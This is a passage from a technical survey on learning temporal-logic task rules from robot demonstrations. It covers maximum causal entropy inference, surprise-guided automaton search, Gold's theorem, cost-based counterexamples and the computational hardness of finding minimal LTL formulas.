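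Suppose a robot can reach its charger by a long, safe path or by a short path beside lava, where wind blows the robot into the lava half the time. An agent choosing at random takes each path equally often and succeeds 75% of the time. The demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time. The maximum entropy model multiplies the random agent's probability of each successful trajectory by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 and of each failed trajectory by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4.

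| Run | Random action | Maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Short path, no gust | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| Short path, gust | 25% | 10% | 10% |

In the maximum entropy column, the gust strikes on only a quarter of the runs along the short path, although the wind has not changed. The model overestimates how often a competent demonstrator would risk the short path because it treats the wind as partly under the demonstrator's control. The error disappears if actions are deterministic and is small if they are nearly deterministic.

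*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) corrected this with a principle from inverse reinforcement learning. Causal entropy measures how uncertain each action is given only what has happened so far. Of all the policies (rules for choosing actions) that succeed with probability p, the model uses the one with the most causal entropy. It keeps the wind's true probabilities and varies only the choice of actions. In the example, the demonstrator must take the short path 20% of the time to succeed on 90% of runs, which gives the last column.

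To find this policy in general, the learner works backwards from the end of a run. Write h for the history so far, a for an action and s for the state that follows. The equations are

V(h) = λ if the run is over and satisfies φ, and 0 if it is over and violates φ,

Q(h, a) = the average of V(h, a, s) over the possible next states s,

V(h) = ln Σₐ e^Q(h, a) if the run is not over,

P(a | h) = e^(Q(h, a) − V(h)).

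These are the soft Bellman equations. They use the logarithm of a sum where the ordinary Bellman equations, which give the best possible policy, use the largest Q(h, a). The resulting policy favours better actions but gives every action some probability. The number λ represents how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and the success rate rises with λ, so the learner can find the λ whose success rate matches p by repeatedly halving an interval.

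In the example, the safe path has Q = λ and the short path has Q = λ/2. With λ = 2.77, e^Q is 16 for the safe path and 4 for the short one. The demonstrator therefore takes the safe path with probability 16/20, or 80%.

### Compressing the tree of histories

The equations are defined over histories because the rule may depend on anything that has happened, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. A robot with four actions, each with two possible outcomes, has eight ways to continue at every step, so there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, histories after ten steps.

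Most of the robot's possible paths differ in ways that do not affect whether it succeeds. Once the robot has touched lava, it has failed, whatever it does next. If two routes bring it to the same tile at the same time and both leave it wet, the same futures are possible from there. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia exploit this redundancy with a binary decision diagram, a compressed form of a tree of yes-or-no choices. The diagram merges identical subtrees and removes any choice whose branches lead to the same place.

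To fit this format, they encode everything in binary. Two bits pick one of four actions, and five fair coin flips produce an event with probability 1/32, such as a slip. The soft Bellman equations work on the compressed diagram if the calculation adds ln 2 for each of the agent's binary choices that the diagram has removed, because two options of equal value V combine to give V + ln 2. Removed coin flips need no adjustment, since the average of two equal values is the same value.

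The researchers prove that the diagram's size grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. For the full wet-robot task over ten steps on an 8×8 grid, the diagram had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

### Learning from failed attempts

Under the causal model, the probability of a trace is the probability of the demonstrator's actions multiplied by the probability of their outcomes. The outcome probabilities are the same under every formula, so they cancel when the learner compares formulas. The learner therefore compares formulas by how probable they make the actions, even if bad luck made the attempt fail.

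Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the causal model on a single run in which the robot heads for a charger, but a downward wind spoils the attempt. They assumed a slip probability of 1/32 and a 90% success rate. Under this model, the true task was more than three times as likely as recharging alone, avoiding lava alone or no rule.

The earlier model uses only the fact that the trace violates the formula, and multiplies the likelihood by 0.1/(1 − q). This factor is smallest for strict rules, so a failure counts most heavily against the true task. Relative to having no rule, the log-likelihoods were −2.83 for avoiding lava, −3.16 for recharging and −3.17 for the true task. These figures match the factor only if they are base-2 logarithms, which would make the true task about nine times less likely than no rule.

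A larger test used six demonstrations of the full task with a limit of ten steps. In one, the robot kept slipping and could not dry off in time. The learner's data had no label marking the failed demonstration. The table gives the natural logarithm of each formula's likelihood, relative to having no rule.

| Formula | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
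| Dry off before recharging | −10 |
| Avoid lava, recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava, dry off | −2 |
| Recharge, dry off | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task scores 12 higher than the next-best candidate, which makes it about 160,000 times as likely. The effect of adding a clause depends on which other clauses are present. Adding "avoid lava" lowers the score by 22 when there are no other clauses and by 1 when the only other clause is to recharge, but raises it by 12 when both other clauses are present.

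The researchers chose these eight formulas by hand and left open how to search for better ones. The shortcut based on implication no longer applies, because a stricter formula does not always score higher when outcomes are partly random. According to the thesis, ruling out more traces can make the demonstrator's actions look like the only good options, but it can also make them look riskier, since fewer of their possible outcomes are acceptable.

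### Searching by surprise

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, uses the demonstrations to guide the search. It looks for paths that the demonstrator could have taken but did not, and guesses which of them the rule forbids.

The method represents rules as finite automata. An automaton reads a trace one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton. The states serve as the automaton's memory, and for the wet-robot task they need to record whether the robot is wet, whether it has recharged and whether it has broken a rule.

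The surprise of the demonstrations under a candidate rule is the negative logarithm of their probability. A demonstration with probability 1/1,000 has a surprise of 6.9. The search repeats four steps:

1. Use the soft Bellman equations to predict how someone following the candidate rule would act.
2. At each point along the demonstrations, calculate whether the surprise would fall if the paths branching off there were worth less to the demonstrator, or if they were worth more.
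3. Choose a point where the effect is large and generate a likely path that branches off there. If the alternatives should be worth less, pick a path that the candidate accepts and label it unacceptable. If they should be worth more, pick one that the candidate rejects and label it acceptable.
4. Find a small automaton that agrees with the labels collected so far, and make it the next candidate.

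Suppose the candidate is "recharge and avoid lava". In the demonstration, the robot slips into the water, walks to a brown tile and then heads for a charger, although a direct route was available. If the candidate implies a 70% chance that the robot leaves the demonstrated path at the water, the robot's actual move has a probability of 30% and adds 1.2 to the surprise. The search therefore generates the direct route from the water to the charger and labels it unacceptable. The next automaton has to reject that route, and one of the simplest ways to do so is to require the robot to dry off before recharging.

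For each action in the demonstrations, step 2 takes the probability, just before the action, of branching off at a given point and subtracts the same probability just after the action. The sum of these differences is the rate at which surprise rises with the value of the alternatives. At the water tile, the robot's move towards the brown tile contributes 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, so the direct route should be worth less.

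The sign can also be negative. If a robot walks along a ledge where it might slip, choosing to step there raises the chance that a slip takes it off the path. The walk is less surprising if the robot could slip and still complete the task, so the search labels a path that recovers from the slip as acceptable.

Some of the guessed labels will be wrong, so the search uses simulated annealing, which usually moves towards better solutions but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The search scores each automaton by its size plus the surprise of the demonstrations, where lower is better, and regularly returns to a set of labels that scored well earlier. The size term also counters the overfitting of the earlier model, since an automaton that accepts only the demonstrated traces will often be larger than one that expresses a general rule.

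The method can fail badly when two actions have the same effect. If the last action of a good demonstration has a duplicate, the duplicate looks like an alternative that the demonstrator rejected. The search will then probably label the duplicate path unacceptable, and therefore the demonstration too. To avoid this, the researchers propose treating all actions as equivalent until some candidate rule gives them different values.

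### Experiments with one or two demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the search on an 8×8 grid where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32. The first experiment used two complete demonstrations. In one, the robot went straight to a charger, and in the other, it slipped into the water and dried off before going to a charger. The learner had no prior information about the rule beyond the four colours. In the second experiment, the learner started with the requirements that the robot recharge and avoid lava, but had only one demonstration, which stopped before the robot reached the charger.

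Two experiments compared the search with two alternatives, one that listed automata from smallest to largest and one that ran the same search but chose branching points at random. In both experiments, the full search found better-scoring automata in far fewer iterations, and in the second it needed fewer than six. Its advantage in running time was smaller.

| Method | Two demonstrations, rule unknown | One demonstration, rule partly known |
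|---|---|---|
| Surprise-guided search | 542 s | 353 s |
| Random branching points | 764 s | 464 s |
| Smallest automata first | 617 s | 820 s |

Planning for each new automaton took most of this time. The researchers considered iterations the fairer measure, because the guided search often revisited automata it had already planned for, while the other two methods examined more distinct ones. But a user would care about total time, and in the first experiment the guided search was only 12% faster than listing automata by size.

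A later version in the thesis took the median of five runs for each setting. With the settings that relied most on surprise, it found its best automaton in 10 to 30 iterations in the first experiment. In the second, it usually needed one or two iterations, while listing automata by size took 13. This version gave size much less weight, with each extra unit lowering an automaton's prior probability by about 2% instead of 63%.

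In both experiments the search found the rule that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. The best automata still differed from the true one, mainly in what they allowed the robot to do after reaching one tile. On this map, with runs of 15 steps, reaching that tile effectively ended the run, so the demonstrations gave almost no evidence about what should happen afterwards. The researchers also removed uncoloured tiles from the traces and merged repeated colours, which biased the search towards rules that do not count steps.

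Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, returned to the same task and held the search to a tougher standard, the score of the true automaton. On its own, the search never matched that score within the iteration limit. They then gave a language model an English description of the task and had it answer whether particular sequences of colours were acceptable. The search tended to find higher-scoring automata when it was allowed more of these questions, and many runs recovered the true rule exactly.

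The demonstrations remained useful even when the description was complete, because the search still needed 5 to 15 iterations to find a good automaton. When the researchers left the drying rule out of the description, the better of their two learners did only slightly worse, apparently because the demonstrations supplied the missing rule. Letting the language model answer "unsure" also helped. Without that option, the model sometimes gave a definite answer even after reasoning that it did not know. These answers added requirements that neither the description nor the demonstrations supported.

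## What successful demonstrations leave undetermined

The learners described so far prefer strict rules to loose ones because they assume something about how demonstrations arise. Without such an assumption, successful demonstrations cannot single out a rule. Consider two traces from the dinner table:

A: {}, {plate}, {plate, bowl}

B: {plate}, {plate}, {plate, bowl}

In B, the plate is already in place when the recording starts. Both traces satisfy every formula in the table below. Size is the number of distinct subformulas, and the last column shows how many of the 64 possible three-step traces satisfy the formula.

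| Formula | Size | Traces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 64 |
| F bowl | 2 | 56 |
| F bowl and ((not bowl) U plate) | 6 | 35 |
| (not bowl) and X (plate and (not bowl) and X (plate and bowl and not X true)) | 13 | 2 |

The last formula accepts only A and B. Its final part, "not X true", holds only at the last step of a trace, so the formula rejects even a trace that matches A or B and then adds a moment of waiting. Many other rules are stricter than "true" but looser than this formula.

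### Which ambiguities matter

Some of these alternatives are different ways of writing the same rule. "G not spill" and "not F spill" accept the same traces, so a robot can use either.

Other formulas differ only on traces that the robot cannot produce. The formula (not bowl) U plate accepts a trace in which the plate and the bowl arrive at the same step, while (not bowl) U (plate and not bowl) rejects it. A one-armed robot that places one piece at a time cannot produce such a trace, so it will behave well under either formula. The difference matters if someone gives the rule to a two-armed robot.

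The ambiguity does harm when candidate formulas disagree about traces that can occur. A robot that has learned only "F bowl" may put the bowl down first and then have nowhere to put the plate. One that has learned a false rule, like the one about the fork and the spoon, will reject acceptable traces. A learner can ask a person about traces on which the formulas disagree, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*.

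### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that more demonstrations do not always solve the problem. In Gold's setting, a learner receives an endless stream of acceptable examples that eventually includes every acceptable example. The learner names a rule after each example, and succeeds if its answer is correct and never changes from some point on. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every rule in a class that contains all finite sets of examples and at least one infinite set. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that the result applies to LTLf formulas.

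For any given learner, the proof constructs a stream on which that learner fails. Suppose the learner succeeds on every finite set of traces, and the true rule is "F bowl", which infinitely many traces satisfy. We first present one of these traces repeatedly. The learner would receive the same stream if that trace were the only acceptable one, so it must eventually output the rule that accepts only that trace. We then add a second trace and alternate between the two until the learner outputs the rule that accepts just those two. We continue adding traces in this way so that every trace satisfying "F bowl" eventually appears. The whole stream is a fair presentation of "F bowl", but the learner never stops changing its output. A learner that settled on "F bowl" early would avoid this, but it would then fail on one of the finite sets.

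Cognitive scientists have used the theorem to argue that children must be born with abilities specific to language, although Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what it shows. Task rules can still be learned from demonstrations, in Gold's sense, if the list of propositions is fixed and the size of formulas is limited, because there are then only finitely many formulas. At each step, the learner names a formula that fits all the traces so far and has no strictly tighter alternative that also fits. Any formula that rejects an acceptable trace is ruled out when that trace appears. Eventually, only formulas that accept every acceptable trace remain, and the true rule is the tightest of them.

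This strategy works only if the true rule is among the candidates and the demonstrator eventually shows everything acceptable, which people with habits do not do. Even with an ideal demonstrator, the argument gives no general limit on how many demonstrations the learner needs.

### The tightest formula within a size limit

Roy and colleagues apply the same idea to a fixed set of demonstrations. Given a size limit n, they look for a formula that accepts every demonstration, has size at most n, and is not strictly looser than any other formula that meets the first two conditions. The third condition excludes the formula "true" whenever a more informative formula meets the other two, and the size limit is meant to exclude a formula that just lists the demonstrations.

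Their search starts from "true". A solver looks for another formula within the limit that fits the demonstrations and rejects at least one trace that the current formula accepts. If the new formula is strictly tighter, it replaces the current one. Otherwise it must accept some trace that the current formula rejects, and the algorithm adds this trace to a list that later candidates must reject. The paper states this condition the wrong way round, which would leave the unwanted candidate in the search. When the solver finds no more such formulas, the current formula is one of the tightest. The algorithm was on average three times as fast as a simpler one that relied only on generated negative examples.

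The method needs no model of the environment or of the demonstrator, but a lot depends on n. For traces A and B and a limit of 2, three formulas tie for tightest:

- F bowl: the bowl must arrive at some point.
- X plate: the plate must be in place at the second step.
- not bowl: there must be no bowl at the first step.

None of these implies another, and the algorithm returns just one. If it returns X plate, a robot will reject anyone who takes one step longer to put down the plate. Raising the limit to 13 does not solve the problem, because the algorithm can then return the formula that lists the two demonstrations, and no formula that fits them can be tighter. The user has to choose a limit in between, and the demonstrations do not show which one.

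### Tight thresholds

The same idea applies to numerical limits on signals. Suppose a robot must always stay within c metres of a router, and its greatest distance in the demonstrations was 9 metres. Any c of 9 or more fits, and 9 is the tightest. TeLEx, a tool that Jha, Tiwari and colleagues published in 2019, takes an STL template from the user and looks for parameter values that the demonstrations satisfy tightly. This implicitly assumes that demonstrators use nearly all the freedom the rule allows. If the true limit is 20 metres and nobody had reason to go further than 9, the learned limit is far too strict.

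The result also depends on the template. In *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026), researchers gave TeLEx 20 paths through a corridor, ten on each side of an obstacle. They had to write the templates and supply a range for every parameter. One template bounded the horizontal position, another both coordinates, and a third used two boxes, one for each part of the run. None of these can express avoiding the obstacle, because any box that contains paths on both sides of it also contains the space between them. A suitable template would need either an "or" or a separate forbidden region.

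In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) tested TeLEx on a demonstration of the shortest path through a required box to a goal. TeLEx was given the form of the rule and had to find the box's edges. In repeated runs it returned different boxes, all of which fitted the path tightly. Their own method found the correct box, but it also used the information that the demonstrator was minimising path length.

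### Cheaper paths that the demonstrator did not take

Chou and colleagues assume that the demonstrator tries to keep some cost low, such as path length or effort, while following the rule. If the demonstrator takes a detour, the rule must require it. The demonstrator does not have to be perfect. Suppose a demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the cheapest acceptable path. Then

cost of any acceptable path ≥ cost of the demonstration / (1 + δ),

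so any possible path that costs less must break the rule. If the demonstrator walks 12 metres and the direct route is 10 metres, a δ of 0.1 gives a bound of 10.9 metres, and the direct route must be unacceptable. With a δ of 0.25, the bound is 9.6 metres and the direct route may be acceptable.

This gives the learner rejected examples without anyone having to spill a drink or hit an obstacle. The learner finds them in a loop:

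1. Find a formula of the current size, starting from one, that accepts every demonstration and rejects every counterexample found so far.
2. For each demonstration, search for a path in the same setting that satisfies the formula and costs less than the bound.
3. If there is such a path, add it to the counterexamples and return to step 1. If there is none for any demonstration, return the formula.
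4. If no formula of the current size remains, increase the size by one.

The loop eliminates formulas that are too loose, but not those that are too strict. The formula "True", for instance, permits the direct route, which then becomes a counterexample. But a formula that accepts only the demonstrated path permits no shorter one, so it fully explains the detour. The learner avoids such a formula only because it tries short formulas first.

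Planning a path for every candidate formula is slow, so Chou and colleagues add a quicker test called spec-optimality. If the demonstrator could have saved effort by skipping a region, the formula must require visiting it. Suppose the demonstrator makes a detour through both a red and a blue region. The formula "visit red or blue" fails the test because either visit alone would satisfy it. But the test cannot always separate "visit both" from "visit red, then blue", because skipping either region would violate both formulas. To tell them apart, the learner has to compare the effort of the demonstrated path with the effort of going to blue first.

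### Finding the edges of a region

The method can also learn where a proposition is true, for example where the red region begins. It does this with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the best path in its neighbourhood has to satisfy. For a cost c and a constraint g ≤ 0, the conditions include

∇c + λ∇g = 0, λ ≥ 0, λg = 0,

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the path and λ measures how strongly the constraint holds the path back. The last condition allows λ to be positive only if the path touches the constraint's boundary.

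Suppose a robot goes from (0, 0) to (4, 0) with one stop on the way, and its cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two legs. The stop with the lowest cost is (2, 0), but the demonstrator stops at (2, 1). A candidate rule is that the stop's height y must be at least some unknown θ, so g = θ − y. The cost is 8 + 2y², which at y = 1 rises by 4 per unit of height. Stationarity requires 4 − λ = 0, so the multiplier λ is 4. Because λ is not zero, g must be zero, and θ is exactly 1. If θ were 0.5, the demonstrator could have reduced the cost by stopping lower.

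For boxes and some other shapes, a solver can choose the formula and the shapes' edges together. If the demonstrations are only roughly optimal, the solver chooses edges that come as close as possible to satisfying the optimality conditions. Poor demonstrations can therefore shift the edges. The form of the formula is less sensitive, because it changes only when the demonstration's cost crosses the bound for a different group of formulas.

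Several sets of edges for a region may fit the same demonstrations. If the form of the rule and the cost function are known, the method can identify points that lie inside the region for every consistent set of edges, and Chou and colleagues prove that these points lie inside the true region. A robot can therefore satisfy the rule by planning to use only those points, even when the region's exact edges are unknown.

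### What the guarantee covers

Chou and colleagues prove that the loop returns a shortest formula under which every demonstration is close enough to optimal. The proof assumes that such a formula is among the candidates, that the demonstrations satisfy the optimality conditions, and that the planner always finds a lower-cost path if one exists. Their planner doesn't guarantee this last condition, because it plans with a simplified model of the robot and then runs an optimiser that may fail. The loop could therefore accept a formula that is too loose. If the cost function is also unknown, the learner must try different cost functions in an outer loop that may never end.

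Even when every assumption holds, the inferred formula can be wrong. In one simulation, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration, the learner inferred everything except that the coffee machine had to come before the goal. On that floor plan, the correct order was also the most efficient, so the demonstrator would have taken the same path without that requirement. The researchers added a demonstration from a second floor plan, where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. The learner then recovered the full formula after rejecting one candidate. Changing the layout helped for the same reason in the study by Sobti and colleagues.

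### Experiments with robot arms and a quadrotor

A simulated arm with seven joints had to press a button on a tap, pick up a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup upright from the moment it was picked up. The researchers recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality and set δ to 0.7, so the method treated a path as forbidden only if its cost was less than about 59% of a demonstration's. The first candidate formula allowed the arm to press the button and pick up the cup in either order, and required the cup to be upright only once the arm reached the customer. The second corrected the upright rule, and the third was the true formula. Each round took 30 minutes.

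Both demonstrations also passed through a region where the robot could have handed over the cup, but the learner did not turn this into a requirement. Passing through the region took no extra effort, so the learner did not need a requirement to explain it. The Bayesian learner of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, tended to add a clause for whatever accompanied success. But the first learner can miss real requirements that take no extra effort to meet. If the shortest path to the bowl's place happens to avoid the centrepiece, near-optimal demonstrations give no evidence that people must avoid it.

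In another simulation, a quadrotor had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. The learner had to infer the formula, the regions and the weights in the cost function. From one demonstration, it mistook one of the regions for the building. It inferred the correct formula from two demonstrations, and the exact regions and weights from four. Solving the problem took 44 minutes.

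The journal version, *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, adds a test on a physical arm. The robot had to put a can of soup in a box, deliver the box while keeping it upright, and then deliver crackers. Nine of the 15 propositions were about irrelevant objects. From a single demonstration in virtual reality, the learner rejected 13 candidates and returned the correct formula in five minutes. The arm then carried out the task in a real room with a different layout.

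The researchers gave the search considerable help. They defined a special operator for rules of the form "whenever this happens, that must be true, and this must happen", and allowed the learner four copies of it, four "ands", one ordering operator and one "eventually". The correct formula uses all of these except the "eventually". Someone who did not know the formula would have had to try other sets of operators, with longer searches and more chances to find a wrong formula first.

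The user also has to choose δ. If it is too low, the learner treats ordinary inefficiency as evidence of a rule. If it is too high, few paths count as forbidden and the learner accepts loose formulas. Chou and colleagues propose estimating δ from repeated demonstrations by fitting a distribution to their costs and extrapolating to the lowest possible cost. With 25 simulated demonstrations, this gave 0.008, just above the true value of 0.007. Real people may be harder to measure. If someone always walks round the left side of a table out of habit, every repetition has a similar cost, so the estimated minimum will be close to that cost even if the right side is shorter. The learner will then infer that the right side is forbidden.

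### Keeping the frequencies

A learner can also postpone deciding which regularities are required. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) do this in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* by recording how often demonstrators chose each next step. Their example is a tower with a red and a yellow block at the base and a green block on top. If seven of ten people start with red and three with yellow, the automaton gives these choices probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A robot normally takes the most probable option, but it can start with yellow if the red block is missing.

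The method finds sub-goals by grouping similar states across the demonstrations, so it does not need propositions in advance. It assumes that people often pass through the states that matter, and treats each group as a sub-goal unless it contains starting states. It then rewrites each demonstration as the order in which the person completed the sub-goals. Each state of the automaton represents the set of sub-goals completed so far. The probability of a transition is the number of times demonstrators took it, divided by the number of times they left the state where it begins.

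Because the state ignores the order of earlier steps, the automaton can accept sequences that nobody demonstrated. Suppose one person completes four sub-goals in the order a, b, c, d and another in the order b, a, d, c. Both pass through the state where a and b are complete, so the automaton also accepts a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed if the two halves of the task are independent. If doing b before a requires doing d before c, the automaton cannot represent that rule. It also cannot represent a rule such as keeping clear of the centrepiece throughout, since it records only completed sub-goals.

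Roy and colleagues list probabilistic state machines among the models that are easier to learn from positive examples. Frequencies add information about what people tend to do. An option that three people in ten choose is clearly acceptable, but one that nobody chooses may be forbidden or merely unpopular. Baert and colleagues give every unseen transition a probability of zero, so if all ten people start with red, their automaton rejects a tower that starts with yellow.

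## The cost of finding the smallest formula that fits

When people supply rejected traces as well as accepted ones, a learner can assume less about how the demonstrations arose. The formula "true" no longer fits, and the learner can look for the smallest formula that accepts one group of traces and rejects the other. Finding a formula that does this is easy if its size doesn't matter. For each pair of an accepted and a rejected trace, the learner describes the first step where they differ, then joins the descriptions with "and" and "or". Neider and Gavran (2018) give this construction in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* and point out that it overfits, because it only lists differences between the examples. Requiring a small formula forces the learner to generalise but makes the problem hard.

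### Counting the candidates

In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023, revised November 2026), Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde state the problem as deciding whether, for a given number k, some formula of size at most k separates the accepted traces from the rejected ones. They write each trace as a word with one letter per step, as if exactly one proposition were true at a time. They count every occurrence of a letter or operator towards the size, whereas Neider and Gavran count a repeated subformula once.

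Suppose "ab" is acceptable and "aab" is not. The only formulas of size 1 are the letters, and both words start with a, so no formula of size 1 separates the two words. The formula X b, which has size 2, separates them because the second letter is b in "ab" and a in "aab".

The brute-force method tests every formula from smallest to largest. A formula of size k is a tree with k nodes. There are at most 4^k tree shapes, and each node is a letter or one of five operators (F, G, X, "and", "or"). With four letters, there are at most 4^k × 9^k = 36^k formulas, or about 60 million for k = 5 and 2.8 trillion for k = 8.

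This bound is very loose because it ignores that "and" needs two branches and F needs one. There are about 3,000 well-formed formulas up to size 5 and about a million up to size 8. But the number still grows seven- or eightfold with each unit of size and passes a trillion at size 15.

### Which operators make the problem hard

A problem is NP-complete if proposed answers are quick to check and a fast method for finding them would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

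Mascle and colleagues classified all 32 sets of operators that can be drawn from F, G, X, "and" and "or", leaving out "not" and "until". Learning is NP-complete if the set contains any of these pairs:

- X and "and"
- X and "or"
- F and "and"
- G and "or"

The pairs with X are hard even with two letters, and the other two pairs are hard with three. That makes 19 of the 32 sets hard. The other 13 allow polynomial-time learning, except that F with "or" becomes NP-complete if the number of letters can grow with the input.

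The easy sets of operators are easy because they can express very little. Without "and" and "or", for example, every useful formula reduces to some number of X operators followed by a, F a, G a or F G a, for some letter a. With four letters and traces of at most ten steps, the learner has only 160 formulas to check.

Finding the smallest formula that fits is hard when formulas combine F ("eventually") with "and", but easy when they combine G ("always") with "and". A formula such as "F a and F b" lists events that must happen, and the learner has to choose which events to include. "G a and G b" can never be true, because each step has only one letter. This argument fails when several propositions can hold at the same step, as on a dinner table where the plate and the bowl can both be in place. The hardness results carry over to such traces, but the easy cases may not.

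Accepting a formula that is nearly the smallest sometimes helps. With X and "and", a formula specifies the letters at certain positions. Any formula that mentions position L has size at least L, and one that specifies the letters at every position up to L has size 3L − 2. A learner that tries each possible last position can therefore find a formula less than three times the smallest size. Mascle and colleagues also prove that no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. For F with "and" and an unlimited alphabet, no fast method can guarantee a factor better than about ln n, where n is the number of rejected traces. This factor is about 7 for 1,000 rejected traces.

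### Choosing people for teams

The proof for F with "or" shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to choose at most k elements so that each of several given sets contains at least one of them. Suppose four people form three teams, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and a manager wants to invite as few people as possible while including someone from every team. One person is not enough, but persons 2 and 3 are.

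Mascle and colleagues turn each team into an accepted trace. Position i holds the letter i if person i is on the team, and the filler letter b otherwise. The only rejected trace has b in every position.

| Trace | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 2 b b | accepted |
| b 2 3 b | accepted |
| b b 3 4 | accepted |
| b b b b | rejected |

Inviting persons 2 and 3 corresponds to the formula F (2 or 3). This formula is true of every accepted trace, because each team has an invited member, and false of the rejected trace. Its size is 4, and inviting k people gives a formula of size 2k.

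The proof also has to show that every small formula yields a valid list of invitations. A formula of size at most 2k mentions at most k letters, because the operators that join them also count toward its size. Suppose none of those letters stands for a member of the team {3, 4}. Then the only letter in that team's trace that can make any part of the formula true is the filler b. The rejected trace has b at every position and the formula contains no "not", so if the formula is true of the team's trace, it is also true of the rejected one and fails to separate them. A fast learner for these formulas would therefore give a fast way to solve any hitting set problem.

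### Adding "until"

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, proved the corresponding result for full LTL, including "not" and "until". Their proof starts from another standard NP-complete problem, whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x₂ or not x₃". Each variable x gets two propositions, one for x and one for "not x". Each condition has an accepted trace in which the propositions for its terms hold forever, and each variable has one in which both of its propositions hold forever. The only rejected trace is one in which no proposition ever holds.

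With three variables, the size limit is 5, just enough to join three propositions with "or". The formula "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" corresponds to making all three variables true. Nothing in these traces ever changes, so the temporal operators don't help tell them apart. The hard part is choosing the propositions, which can be difficult even if the rule doesn't involve time.

In *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024), Bordais, Neider and Roy extended this to every choice of binary operators, which join two formulas, such as "and", "or" and "until". Learning is NP-complete if a formula can use any number of binary operators, but learning LTL takes polynomial time if the maximum number is fixed in advance. For example, a formula with three binary operators mentions at most four different propositions, and there are only 20⁴ = 160,000 ways to fill four places from a list of 20. The exponent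 rises with the limit, so setting a limit helps only when it is small.

### Handing the search to a satisfiability solver

A satisfiability solver takes a formula of ordinary logic, without temporal operators, and either finds values for its variables that make it true or proves that there are none. Modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables. Neider and Gavran use one to ask whether any temporal formula of size 1 fits the traces, then size 2, and so on. Their encoding has three kinds of true-or-false variable:

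- Label variables state which letter or operator each node of the unknown formula carries.
- Child variables state which nodes each operator applies to. Children have lower numbers than their parents, so the last node is the whole formula.
- Value variables state whether the subformula at each node is true at each step of each trace.

Constraints give every node exactly one label and make the values follow the meanings of the operators. For example, if node 5 is "not" applied to node 3, the two nodes must have opposite values at every step. The last node must be true at the first step of every accepted trace and false at the first step of every rejected one.

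For "ab" and "aab", the solver finds no solution at size 1. At size 2 it can label node 1 with b and node 2 with X, which fixes these values:

| Node | Subformula | Values on ab (accepted) | Values on aab (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 2 | X b | 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

In the bottom row, the first value is 1 for the accepted trace and 0 for the rejected one, as required.

Because the size rises by one each time, the first formula found is minimal. If several formulas have that size, the method returns whichever the solver finds first, though the user can ask for more.

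Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 samples generated from common specification patterns. It frequently timed out when the traces in a sample totalled more than about 2,000 steps (for example, 200 traces of ten steps each). For larger samples, they ran the solver on small subsets of the traces and used the resulting formulas as the questions in a decision tree. With subsets of size three and the better of two sampling strategies, this approach never timed out and took 21 seconds on average. The formulas it produced were on average 1.41 times as large as the minimal ones, although about 70% were the same size.

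### Listing formulas quickly

Brute-force enumeration becomes practical when testing each formula takes very little computation. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for graphics processors that Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger published in 2024. The algorithm stores rows of values like those in the table above and calculates each new row from existing ones. For instance, the row for X b is the row for b moved one place to the left, with a zero at the end.

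The algorithm also discards duplicates. On "ab" and "aab", the formula G b has the same values as b, since b holds only at the last step. Any larger formula that contains G b would have the same values with b in its place, so the algorithm keeps only b. This loses no solutions, and the first formula that separates the traces is still minimal.

But memory runs out soon after size 8. Bathie and colleagues' own tool, Bolt, enumerates formulas up to that size and then combines them using only "and" and "or". For these combinations, only the value at the first step of each trace matters, so the rows are much shorter. Bolt keeps the 100 most accurate combinations of each size. If these are not enough, it splits the traces into smaller groups, solves each separately and joins the results. Bolt can miss the smallest formula, but its formulas were on average only 1% larger than the smallest found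 by any tested tool.

Another approach is to search only formulas without "until". *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents Scarlet, a tool that does this. It usually returns some formula early, then looks for smaller ones. Bathie and colleagues compared the tools on tasks with traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps and between 5 and 100 traces of each kind, allowing a minute for each task. The graphics-processor algorithm could not handle traces of 64 steps, so the table compares the tools separately on shorter traces. Each tool's average time covers only the tasks it solved.

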